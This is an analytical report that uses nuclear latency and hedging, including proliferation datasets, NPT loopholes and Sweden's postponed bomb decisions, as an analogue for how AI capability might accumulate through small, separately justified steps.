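# Nuclear Latency and Hedging as an Analogue for the Gradual Buildup of AI Capability

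## What are nuclear latency and nuclear hedging, and why compare them with AI?

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technical capacity to make nuclear weapons but has not made them. Nuclear hedging is a government's policy of keeping, or appearing to keep, the option of building them fairly quickly. About thirty states explored nuclear weapons, or at least the means to make them, between the 1950s and the 1980s. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) lists India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea among those that went on to build them, and Israel as presumed to have done so. Most of the others stopped before building a weapon or reversed course, and several kept much of what they had built. This report compares nuclear latency and hedging with AI because AI capability may also accumulate in stages, without a single moment when someone chooses to create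 something dangerous.

### Fissile material, weaponization and delivery

A nuclear bomb needs a core of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Neither occurs in nature, and fissile material is the hardest ingredient to obtain. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, conservatively estimates that a first bomb requires 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

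The uranium route starts with ore. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Most power stations need a higher share of uranium-235, which enrichment plants provide. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the usual levels as under 5 percent for power reactors, up to 20 percent for research reactors, and about 90 percent for weapons. Reactor fuel is closer to weapons grade than these percentages suggest, because enriching uranium to 5 percent already removes well over four-fifths of the uranium-238 that accompanies each atom of uranium-235. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 19 at 5 percent enrichment and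 4 at 20 percent. At 90 percent, there is roughly one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the same gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the lighter isotope, can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. The enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands sells fuel worldwide and is licensed to enrich uranium to no more than 6 percent. The IAEA's *Inspecting the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* explains that such plants are under international inspection because their technology could also produce weapons-grade uranium.

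In a nuclear reactor, uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns, through further reactions, into plutonium. This happens in essentially every reactor in the world, according to *Fissile Material Basics*, a primer from IEER, an American energy research institute. The plutonium stays mixed into the spent fuel and is unusable until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that reprocessing is easier in principle than enrichment because it separates different elements rather than isotopes of the same element. In practice, the fuel is so radioactive that operators must work by remote control behind heavy shielding. Separated plutonium can go into fresh reactor fuel or a weapon.

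Weaponization is the work of turning fissile material into a bomb. It involves designing the device, shaping the metal core and, in the implosion design, surrounding it with high explosive that squeezes it evenly until a chain reaction takes hold. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee that Iran was a few weeks from weapons-grade uranium, with weaponization still to follow, as JNS reported in *Iran ‘frighteningly close’ to weapons-grade uranium*. A usable weapon also needs a missile or aircraft that can carry it, and armed forces with the procedures to guard and fire it. Levite and Dalton treat these as separate tasks and note that a state can be well ahead on one and behind on another. Two countries can therefore be close to a bomb in different ways, one with plenty of enriched uranium but no warhead design and the other with a finished design but no uranium. Ali Akbar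 Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared the country's position in 2024 to owning the parts of a car. He said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, but each part served its own purpose.

### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves open

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article II, every other member agrees not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Article III requires those members to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in their peaceful programs. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article X lets a member leave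 on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

The treaty does not define "manufacture", limit enrichment, or prohibit reprocessing or stockpiling the plutonium it yields. Even enriching uranium beyond 20 percent or casting it into metal, which have few civilian uses, break no general legal ban. Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood this and accepted the gap because many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could return to it in an emergency. One participant at a 2014 workshop in Washington, summarized in Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (2014), called the allowance essential to the treaty's entry into force. Italy, for example, pushed ahead with its fuel-cycle programs while delaying ratification, Levite and Dalton note, and for several years tried to preserve the option of producing weapons.

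The IAEA's nonproliferation mandate covers nuclear material and related activities, but no standing international body is responsible for checking warhead design or missiles. A member can therefore come within months of a bomb, under inspection, without clearly breaking its commitments. There is a limit to how close it can come. Levite and Dalton think a state hours or days from assembling a weapon has presumably passed that limit, though nobody has agreed where it is.

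Some lawyers and officials dispute that the treaty gives every country a right to enrich uranium. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, calls this reading of Article IV a "pernicious idea" and blames governments for letting Iran's version of the argument go unchallenged. Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing, and it ties the right it grants to peaceful purposes and to the prohibition in Article II, so the text leaves room for Ford's view. But even if no state has a positive right to enrich, the treaty contains no rule against it.

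### Having the capacity and wanting the option

Because the same plants can serve civilian and weapons programs, a state can acquire latency without trying to. Pilat describes latency as having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and skills needed for nuclear weapons, short of full weaponization. Scholars usually measure it by whether a state has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, which is easier to observe. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, prefers to treat latency as a spectrum. A country with a uranium mine and a small research reactor sits near the bottom, while one with large enrichment plants, expertise in the right kind of explosives and suitable missiles sits near the top. A country's position depends on its capabilities, so it doesn't show whether the country intends to build weapons.

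Bowen and Moran (2015), in *Living with nuclear hedging*, describe hedging as "latency with intent". Germany and Iran both have a stake in enrichment, but only Iran pursued it partly to have the option of building a bomb. Germany belongs to URENCO, the consortium that runs the Almelo plant, and Ford observes that nobody worries much about this. By April 2015, Iran had installed some 19,000 centrifuges, far more than its civilian program needed, even though Russia was due to build and fuel Iran's next reactors. By 2023 it held uranium enriched to 60 percent. During the regional war that began that year, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their adversaries crossed certain lines. Brewer concludes that Iran halted a covert weapons program in 2003 and then spent two decades developing the option to build a weapon.

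Ford adds that Germany is not particularly close to a weapon anyway, so the two countries differ in how close they are to one as well as in purpose. It would be harder to find two countries that differed only in purpose, and much harder to prove that they did.

Writers also define these terms differently. Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capacity that builds up unintentionally, without a plan for a weapons option, so a state that starts to hedge is no longer merely latent. Brewer treats Iran as having been both latent and a hedger. His usage is more convenient because it separates capacity from policy, so one can ask how much a state is able to do before asking why it has that ability. Both also call the most advanced cases "threshold" states, a term Levite and Dalton reserve for states that could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding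 to build one.

### The bombs that never came

In the 1960s, analysts expected dozens of states to acquire nuclear weapons. Decades later only a handful had them, although many governments had started pursuing them or seemed to have done so. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) gave two explanations. The first was that the United States had created a political climate that encouraged would-be nuclear states to hold back. The second was that observers had misread many of those states, which were taking a third course between pursuing a bomb and giving one up. Levite named this course nuclear hedging.

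Levite defined nuclear hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or at least seeming to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years, using the country's own technical capacity. The definition is broad enough to include a government that only appears to have the option, and its time range covers both a country with bomb material in storage and one that would still have to produce it. Levite concluded that nonproliferation policy depends above all on buying time, which makes sense if many of the states in question have not decided whether to build weapons.

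Levite returned to the puzzle seventeen years later. *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite, 2019) argues that intelligence estimates, and the academic studies that relied on them, were often alarmist. Analysts saw weapons programs where there was little or no desire for weapons, because they had not seriously considered what else could explain activity that looked military. If some of the supposed near-misses were never attempts, it is less puzzling that so few states built bombs, and lists of "suspected programs" partly reflect what foreign analysts feared. A researcher who uses such a list to study what stopped each state from building a bomb will sometimes be studying states that never tried to build one.

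Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, accepts that latency is real but finds it hard to pin down, because it comes in degrees and almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it truly wanted to. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how. American planners saw the difficulty as early as 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy, conceded that an international authority could not defend its plants against the country in which they stood. Defined broadly, "latent" covers most of the industrial world and so doesn't help tell countries apart. Ford still uses the concept, but he relies on how close a state is to a bomb and which state it is, which brings back the judgments about motive that a technical measure was meant to avoid. Any borrowing of the idea for AI faces the same problem, since a loose definition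 of latency would fit every country with programmers and a power grid.

### The claim about AI

Participants in the 2014 workshop heard a suggestion that nuclear latency is one case of a broader phenomenon. Pilat's report calls this phenomenon "strategic latency", the spread of powerful science and technology with both civilian and military uses. The report gives nanotechnology, materials science, advanced manufacturing and biotechnology as examples, but not AI.

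Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so a model loses that status as better ones appear. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, are publicly available. AI latency would be the capacity to build or deploy a sufficiently capable model quickly if needed, without having a frontier model now.

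The claim to be tested is that AI capability grows through many small steps, each with its own justification, and that these steps may produce a dangerous capability without anyone having to decide to create it. A company builds a larger data center because customers are waiting, or adopts a better training method because it saves money. A government pays for chips to support its universities. If the claim is right, we may learn more about AI from the record of states that hedged than from bomb-decision studies, which treat proliferation as a government's choice whether to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

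Some nuclear scholars are already dissatisfied with describing nuclear programs in terms of decisions. Bowen and Moran objected that analysts of Iran had reduced the matter to acquisition versus restraint and so missed a strategy that was neither. Levite and Dalton observe that nuclear work can run ahead of any formal decision, or follow one that leaders made only tacitly, and that technical staff may push further than officials know. But they insist that states reach the threshold mainly through choices, even if nobody writes them down. Small steps do not by themselves prove that a state is drifting, because a government can conceal a large decision in a series of modest budgets.

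The claim is stronger if the archives show that states came close to having a bomb through measures that ministers defended one at a time, while postponing or never raising the question of whether to build it. It is stronger still if AI developers and governments justify their steps in the same way, and if outsiders have similar trouble telling preparation from intent. The claim also requires an AI equivalent of the unfinished bomb, because a hedger by definition holds something back.

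The comparison with hedging loses support if the documents show that leaders decided to build the bomb before engineers began the work. The most damaging finding about AI would be that developers openly set out to build the most capable system they can and use it as soon as it works, which looks more like a race for the bomb than like hedging. The comparison would also be weaker if a dangerous capability arrived complete with the trained model, with no separate stage of weaponization. The actors differ too, since Levite's definition describes a national strategy, whereas private companies train many of the leading AI models. Participants in the 2014 workshop could not agree on whether a corporation can have latent capability at all. A poor fit with hedging would not automatically justify studying bomb decisions instead, since AI may resemble neither.

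## Do governments decide to build a bomb, or drift toward one?

Most researchers who study the spread of nuclear weapons look for the conditions that lead a government to seek a bomb, such as dangerous enemies, unreliable allies or a wish for prestige. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, objects that most of them ask why states want nuclear weapons and largely ignore how they pursue them. Yet Narang lists hedging as a strategy of proliferation, alongside sprinting and hiding, so he too treats a hedging government as one with a plan. The alternative view is that governments take smaller steps toward a bomb and only later, if ever, face the question of whether to build one. Which view the evidence favors depends a good deal on how researchers record what a government did.

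### Putting a date on a decision

Stephen Meyer's *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984) gave the field its basic distinction between a state's latent capacity to make nuclear weapons and its decision to use that capacity. This let Meyer ask whether capacity leads to weapons by itself or only where a government also wants them. He judged capacity from ten national indicators, including uranium deposits, steel and nitric acid production, electricity supply, and the availability of metallurgists and chemical engineers. He could not count some of these directly. According to McKinney's *Reactive Latency* (2019), Meyer assumed a country had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and explosives and electronics specialists if it assembled cars, radios or televisions. By these measures, 34 states could have made nuclear weapons in 1982.

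To study how governments decide to build a bomb, researchers need to date the steps toward it. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divide the path to a weapon into three stages: exploring, pursuing and acquiring. A state explores when its leaders authorize a look at the weapons option, or when its nuclear research has ties to the defense agencies that would run a weapons project. It pursues when it makes an explicit effort to acquire the bomb. Switzerland, which seriously considered nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, explored without pursuing. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, use two stages, a weapons production program and actual possession, and describe the program as, in practice, a precondition for the bomb. Their 2007 article looks for the causes of each stage.

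Other researchers have relied heavily on these dates. Analysts at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States built a model to predict which states would seek nuclear weapons and tested it on past years. They treated each country's category in Singh and Way's data as the correct answer for those years.

The two datasets disagree about several countries, however, as *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) shows. Singh and Way date the start of South Africa's program to 1974, and Jo and Gartzke date it to 1971. An updated version of Singh and Way's data counts Egypt and Libya as having pursued nuclear weapons for some years, while Jo and Gartzke's does not. Jo and Gartzke credit Sweden and Yugoslavia with full weapons programs, but Singh and Way place both below that level. These disagreements reflect different thresholds rather than careless mistakes, and a country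 that approached the bomb gradually is the kind most likely to fall between them.

The way bomb-decision studies code their data seriously limits what they can show about whether states drift toward a bomb. Coders mark each country as a zero until the year they judge that it began a program, and as a one afterwards. Ten years of small approvals and a single cabinet vote therefore look identical in the data. Researchers can use these studies to identify which kinds of state tend to start a program, but not to show that starting one felt like a decision to the people involved, because the method assumes that each program had a definite start.

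### Personalist dictators

For some years, these studies found that a country's form of government made little difference. Singh and Way found that democracy had no clear effect on whether states explored or pursued nuclear weapons, and Jo and Gartzke found a negligible effect on both weapons programs and possession. Way and Weeks thought this was the wrong comparison, because a scale from autocracy to democracy groups Saddam Hussein's regime with those in which a party committee can dismiss its own chairman. They separated out personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the state and neither the army nor a ruling party has much independent power.

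Way and Weeks expected personalist rulers to want the bomb more than other leaders do and to meet less resistance in seeking it. Such a ruler fears foreign intervention, but a competent army might overthrow him. A nuclear program offers protection from outsiders and puts the new military power in the hands of scientists rather than soldiers. Few people at home can object to the expense. The published version, *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014), gives the same two reasons: the ruler is concerned for the security of his regime, and the constraints on him are weak.

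The 2012 draft covers the years 1946 to 2009. For most of that period, Way and Weeks measured personalism with eight yes-or-no questions about each regime, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on his favor. Mao's and Stalin's regimes count as personalist, but Khrushchev's does not. Each observation is one country in one year, and a country leaves the data once it acquires nuclear weapons. Using Singh and Way's dates for when countries pursued the bomb, personalist regimes were doing so in 7 percent of their years, compared with 2.1 percent for other regimes. Using Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 percent.

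These raw rates could mislead if personalist regimes happen to arise in dangerous neighborhoods or in countries with unusual resources. Way and Weeks therefore estimated logistic regressions, which relate a set of characteristics to the odds of an outcome (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). When they excluded countries whose economies were too small for them to be plausible candidates, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing nuclear weapons were 4.95 times those of other regimes on Singh and Way's dates and 6.11 times on Jo and Gartzke's. If a non-personalist regime had a 2 percent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, multiplying its odds by 4.95 would raise that chance to about 9 percent.

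Their choice of control variables is unusual, and the result partly depends on accepting it. Earlier studies had controlled for a state's record of military disputes. Way and Weeks left this out of their main models because personalist dictators start more conflicts than other leaders, so a violent record is partly a consequence of the regime. They compare the problem to estimating how education affects earnings while holding occupation constant, which removes much of education's effect. They measured danger by the number of a country's land borders, which dictators rarely choose. When they added disputes and rivalries back in as a check, the association held. It also held with fixed effects, which compare a country only with itself at other times, and when they removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. The result was significant at the .001 level in 20 of 21 such variations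 and at .003 in the other. Counting exploration as well as pursuit made the estimates slightly smaller.

A harder objection is that personalist regimes may be bad at building bombs. On Singh and Way's dates, Libya pursued one without success from 1970 to 2003, and each of those years counts as evidence that personalist regimes pursue nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks answered by modeling only when programs start, using the hazard model h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx). The term h(t) is the risk that a country starts a program in year t, given that it has not yet done so, h₀(t) is a baseline risk common to all countries, and x is 1 for a personalist regime and 0 for any other. In their first model, exp(β) was 2.49, so a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as others to start a program in a given year.

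This is the paper's most relevant number on whether governments decide to build a bomb, and also its shakiest. The data contain 17 program starts on one set of dates and 15 on the other. The p-values range from .023 to .089 depending on the specification, so some estimates miss the conventional .05 threshold. Way and Weeks fairly point out that having so few events makes the test demanding. But it also means that a single coding decision, such as whether Egypt had a program, can affect the result.

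If the finding holds, it is evidence against drift as a general explanation of why states seek the bomb. Whether one man can overrule everybody else should matter little if engineering momentum and bureaucratic habit drive the process. The finding is less informative about states such as Sweden and Switzerland, where many people had a say and the work stopped short of a bomb.

### Counting plants instead of programs

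Researchers can avoid judging a state's intentions by measuring what it is able to do. Meyer's indicators were an early attempt at this, but researchers who built on them had problems. Richard Stoll updated the data to 1992 and assumed that any country could buy uranium on the world market, which raised the number of capable states from 34 to 48. Jo and Gartzke dropped three of Meyer's indicators. On their scale, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible capacity in 2001, although none of them could make fissile material. McKinney repeats political scientist Scott Sagan's complaint that the same scale ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea.

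Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, replaced the indicators with a catalogue of enrichment and reprocessing plants. They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources for evidence of plants in each. They listed a plant only if they had at least two independent sources for it. To rule a country out, they wanted five sources indicating that it had never pursued such plants, and 38 countries met that test. The remaining 31 built 241 plants between 1939 and 2012. Ten of the 31 went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

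The threshold is low, because any working plant makes a state latent, even a laboratory that handles tiny quantities. Laboratories make up 40 percent of the list. Fuhrmann and Tkach say that other researchers can set a higher threshold. McKinney's table, drawn from the same data, shows that only 22 states ever ran a pilot-scale plant, the intermediate size between a laboratory and an industrial facility. A threshold at that size would exclude Australia, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, among others.

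Bradley Smith and William Spaniel dealt with differences of degree in another way, with a measure called ν-CLEAR. They treat nuclear proficiency as not directly observable and estimate it statistically from a range of visible indicators. Some indicators can be more informative than others, and each score has a margin of uncertainty. Such a score suits the idea of drift better than a yes-or-no category does, because it can rise slowly for years without any single event.

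*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) counts 32 latent states rather than 31 and does not explain the difference, which probably comes from revisions to the data. Fuhrmann and Tkach's article describes 241 plants, while *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann 2016) lists 253, and the dozen extra plants could easily add one more country. McKinney writes of 31 latent states in her text but names 32 in her table. Both totals include ten states that built weapons, so the additional country must be one that did not.

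Of the 32 states that Whitlark and Mehta count, ten joined the nuclear club and another 17 had a weapons program at some time without joining it. Only five never had one: Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that drift is rare, since 27 of the 32 had a weapons program at some point.

I would be wrong to take them at face value.

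The definition of "weapons program" must be broad here. If the 32 are the countries in McKinney's table, then by subtraction the 17 include Italy, Japan and Norway. Way and Weeks used stricter definitions, which gave them only 17 or 15 program starts from 1946 onward, including those of states that succeeded. By that standard, about half of all latent states never pursued a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach's figures fall in between. They found that 22 of their 31 states had at least one plant with a military purpose, which they defined as belonging to a weapons program, making bomb material or involving the armed forces. The other nine had only civilian plants. The number of states that could have drifted into latency therefore ranges from five to about fifteen, depending on how much a government must do before a researcher counts it as having a program.

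### What predicts latency

Whitlark and Mehta report that alliances, enduring rivalries and economic capacity drive states toward latency. Worries about access to energy markets and domestic energy consumption generally do not, whatever governments say in public. They conclude that the motives are similar, but not identical, to those for seeking nuclear weapons. For these findings they cite their own statistical paper, then under review, but give no estimates, so the strength of each effect is unclear.

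Their earlier article, from 2016, gives a slightly different picture in McKinney's summary. States with nuclear-armed rivals were more likely to seek latency, and security commitments from powerful allies did little to prevent it. Large oil consumers were also more likely to seek it, so energy may have been part of the motive. The strongest evidence for drift is a close correlation between latency and industrial capability. Mehta and Whitlark suggested that some states may acquire the technology simply because they have the resources and the opportunity, a possibility they called technological determinism.

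McKinney tested whether latency spreads between neighbors, using data on every state from 1945 to 2000. Having a neighbor with a commercial-scale enrichment or reprocessing plant made a state more likely to become latent, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Having a nuclear-armed neighbor had a significant effect in many of her models. She takes this as a sign that governments may build plants in response to milder threats than would lead them to build bombs. That would fit hedging but not a purely technical drift, in which neighbors should make no difference.

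None of these results cleanly separates the two accounts. A rich country with a dangerous neighbor has both the engineers to build an enrichment plant and a reason to want one, and a regression cannot show what its ministers were thinking.

Regime type might help answer this question, because a personalist ruler should have more influence where leaders make the choices than where engineers and officials carry the work along. *When personalism matters* (2024) looks for such an effect on latency by combining Fuhrmann and Tkach's catalogue with Way and Weeks's measure of personalism for 1945 to 2000. With other characteristics held at typical values, the predicted probability of latency was about 9.9 percent for personalist regimes and 5.3 percent for others. The effect remained when each country was compared with itself over time, but population and income per person, which had predicted latency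 across countries, no longer did.

This looks like Way and Weeks's result carried over to latency, and it may be little more than that. The study counts a state as latent from the time it runs even a laboratory-scale plant until it acquires a bomb, so years of active weapons work count as years of latency. The catalogue includes both Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Gaddafi. The latency model controls for land borders, population, national capabilities and income, but not for whether the state was pursuing nuclear weapons. *When personalism matters* describes latency as most likely a stepping stone to the bomb. Testing for hedging would require excluding the years of active pursuit and checking whether personalist regimes still build more plants, which this study does not do. McKinney controlled for regime type, but she used the autocracy-to-democracy scale that Way and Weeks blamed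 for hiding the effect.

### Orders and plants

The dates also bear on this question. The table lists the ten states that built nuclear weapons. The years for plants and weapons come from McKinney's tables, which draw on data from Fuhrmann and from Jo and Gartzke.

| State | First enrichment or reprocessing | Coded as nuclear-armed | First known test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1941 | 1945 | 1945 |
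| Soviet Union | 1941 | 1949 | 1949 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1952 | 1952 |
| France | 1949 | 1960 | 1960 |
| China | 1958 | 1964 | 1964 |
| Israel | 1963 | 1966 | None confirmed |
| India | 1964 | 1988 | 1974 |
| South Africa | 1967 | 1979 | None confirmed |
| Pakistan | 1973 | 1987 | 1998 |
| North Korea | 1975 | 2006 | 2006 |

Britain had its first plant and its first bomb in the same year, while North Korea's first bomb came 31 years after its first plant. The Netherlands has had enrichment since 1973 and has never built a weapon. States with the technology evidently do not move toward a bomb at the regular pace that a simple version of drift would suggest.

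Even the year a state got the bomb is uncertain for four of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons. Israel and South Africa have no confirmed test. India exploded a device in 1974, 14 years before the coders call it nuclear-armed, and Pakistan tested 11 years after its coded date. *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, a 2010 article by Jacques Hymans, addresses this problem. A test is easy to observe, but using it as the criterion leaves out states that never conduct one. The usual alternative, possession of enough fissile material for a bomb, depends on outside estimates and can count a state as armed before it has a working design. If scholars cannot agree on when a state got the bomb, they will have more trouble agreeing on when it decided to build one.

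Lisa Koch's *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) treats a weapons program as a sequence of decisions, in which leaders may speed up, slow down or abandon the work long after it has begun. On this view, governments still make choices, but no single date marks the decision to build a bomb. This also makes deciding harder to distinguish from drifting. A cabinet that approves a reactor, then a reprocessing plant and then a study of warhead design has made three decisions, but may never have discussed whether the country should have a bomb.

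In some countries, though, leaders did discuss whether to build a bomb, and historians know when. A small group of British ministers under Clement Attlee decided to build one in January 1947, five years before Britain separated any plutonium on the dates above. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered Pakistan's scientists in January 1972 and told them he wanted a bomb, a year before the country's first plant appears in the data. In both cases the decision led to the latency, so neither can usefully be called drift.

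In France, much of the work began before the order. The country had a laboratory-scale plant by 1949 and a pilot-scale one by 1954, and its atomic energy commission expanded plutonium production under plans that successive governments presented as civilian. In April 1958, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard signed the order to prepare a nuclear test, with much of the necessary work already under way. France's order can be dated too, but it followed nearly a decade in which officials had made it much easier to give. Historians still disagree about whether a meeting that Pierre Mendès France chaired in December 1954 had already settled the matter.

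## How did Sweden approach a bomb without deciding to build one?

Sweden prepared for a bomb much as France did, by planning a civilian nuclear industry that could also supply plutonium for weapons. But no Swedish prime minister signed an order like Gaillard's. From 1945 until the late 1960s, Swedish governments paid for research, approved reactors and put off deciding whether to build a weapon. The fullest account of the technical work is Jonter's *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), which draws on declassified files from Sweden's defense research institute. Sweden's nuclear regulator commissioned it to show the IAEA that all weapons research had ended. The regulator therefore had a reason to want a reassuring history, though Jonter, a historian, contradicts the government's own earlier inquiry on an important point.

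### Power first, plutonium on the side

The Swedish National Defense Research Institute, or FOA, opened in April 1945. On 17 August, eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Supreme Commander's representative on FOA's council asked for a report on what was known about the new weapon. FOA's main task was to find out how Sweden could protect itself, but from the start its researchers also looked into making a bomb.

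In December 1945, Gustaf Ljunggren, who ran FOA's chemistry department, proposed the approach that Sweden followed for most of the next twenty years. The Americans had started with a weapons program, and civilian nuclear energy was a by-product. Ljunggren suggested that Sweden instead build reactors to generate energy, which would yield plutonium as a by-product.

In this proposal, a senior official described civilian nuclear power as a route to weapons before Sweden had any reactors, which suggests that the country didn't simply drift toward a bomb. But the proposal didn't commit anyone to building one, and it meant later governments could approve each reactor or uranium works for reasons unrelated to weapons.

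In 1947, the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop nuclear energy. The state owned four-sevenths of it, and private mining, steel and manufacturing firms owned the rest, according to Andreas Persbo's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (Part 1)* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). In December 1949, FOA and the company agreed that FOA would handle military research, AB Atomenergi would handle the industrial side, and they would share their results. The company would also put its resources at FOA's disposal in a serious military situation. The government approved the agreement in September 1950.

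The two partners' needs also shaped the choice of reactor. Reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier type of hydrogen, can run on natural uranium, and Sweden had large deposits of low-grade uranium ore. By using its own fuel, Sweden could avoid buying enriched uranium from the United States, which forbade its customers to use the fuel for weapons. In *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, Jonter (2019) writes that AB Atomenergi built two heavy-water reactors with weapons-grade plutonium in mind. Neither produced plutonium for a weapon. The one at Ågesta, south of Stockholm, started up in 1963 and heated a suburb until 1974. The other, at Marviken on the Baltic coast, never operated.

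Heavy water was harder to secure than uranium. Norway could sell it without demanding inspections, but Swedish planners doubted that Norway could supply enough. They hoped to build their own plant at Ljungaverk, in the north, but never did.

Until the mid-1950s, only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed these plans. The head of the air force called publicly for Swedish nuclear weapons in 1952. In 1954, the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, recommended them in a published defense report. He wanted them mainly to use against an invasion, but also as a deterrent. From then on, the political parties had to take a position.

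### Two programs and a postponed vote

Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favored a Swedish bomb. The Conservatives wanted one too, but his own party was divided. Its women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the bomb's most determined opponent. The cabinet first met to discuss the subject in November 1955, ten years after the research began.

In February 1956, Erlander proposed to the party's board that Sweden wait. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about what production would require, and that a Swedish decision could complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The board agreed to postpone the matter until 1958. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest. Still, each side had some reason to accept the delay, since it gave opponents time to campaign and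 supporters time to continue the technical preparations.

By 1958, FOA's researchers thought they knew enough for parliament to decide whether to build a bomb. They drew up two research programs, one for each possible decision. The device program would provide the knowledge needed to design and manufacture a weapon. The protection program would study how Sweden could defend itself against a nuclear-armed enemy, including what nuclear weapons would mean for tactics, equipment and fortifications.

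The two programs were closer in size than their purposes suggest. FOA estimated that between 1959 and 1965 the device program would need 395 people and 120 million kronor, and the protection program 283 people and 100 million kronor. Rejecting the bomb would therefore save only a sixth of the research cost. The protection program even included producing plutonium, although not necessarily of weapons grade.

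In July 1958, parliament approved only the protection program. The government's bill ruled out research aimed directly at designing weapons unless parliament voted for it. The government argued that the country was not ready to decide on the bomb, and that protection research in the meantime would leave it able to go either way. Swedish politicians called this policy freedom of action. It closely fits the definition of hedging that Levite wrote four decades later.

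The policy was contradictory, because preserving a real choice required working out what a Swedish weapon would need, and parliament had just told FOA not to do research directed at making one. A Social Democratic committee, chaired by Erlander with the future prime minister Olof Palme as secretary, reported on the problem in December 1959. It concluded that nobody could draw a precise line between protection research and design research, and recommended defining protection research more broadly, with the government ruling on doubtful cases. The committee thought design research itself could wait until at least 1963 without Sweden losing its freedom of action.

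The government largely followed this advice. For the 1960–61 budget year, FOA requested another 5.6 million kronor, at the Supreme Commander's urging, to prepare information for designing a weapon. Defense Minister Sven Andersson turned the request down, but in the same bill he said the existing limits on protection research were far too narrow and promised to widen them. A May 1960 directive then allowed FOA to study the effects of different nuclear weapons and the conditions for using them in combat, but prohibited research "directed towards producing basic technical and economic information" for manufacturing or testing them.

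### What the protection label covered

The public heard little more about this until April 1985, when the technical magazine *Ny Teknik* published an investigation by the journalist Christer Larsson. *History of the Swedish Atom Bomb* (Larsson, 1985) described weapons development that was unknown to the public and parliament but known to a handful of officers, technicians and politicians around Erlander. Larsson claimed that this inner circle had pushed through design research and plutonium work against parliament's guidelines, and that by 1965 Sweden was six months from its first weapon.

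The government reacted within a day or so. The Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report* quoted Defense Minister Anders Thunborg calling reports that Sweden possessed nuclear weapons "utterly false". FOA confirmed that it had set off ten explosions involving plutonium in 1972. It said these were conventional explosions in government-approved protection research and that the plutonium had not detonated. Thunborg asked Olof Forssberg, his ministry's senior legal expert, to investigate.

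Forssberg, who had full access to FOA's archive, reported in 1987 that the institute had always kept within the rules. He found that its main purpose was to understand nuclear weapons well enough to fight and survive against them, and that until 1968 an important secondary purpose was to preserve Sweden's freedom to make its own. In his reading, parliament had banned only research aimed directly at design, and had accepted that protection research would touch on design.

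Jonter's conclusion lies between the two. He rejects Larsson's claim that FOA and the government deceived parliament, because parliament's defense committee had the right to see the secret information, even though most members never learned its contents. He also thinks Larsson exaggerated what the 1958 vote forbade. But he finds that FOA overstepped its limits on a few occasions between 1958 and 1962.

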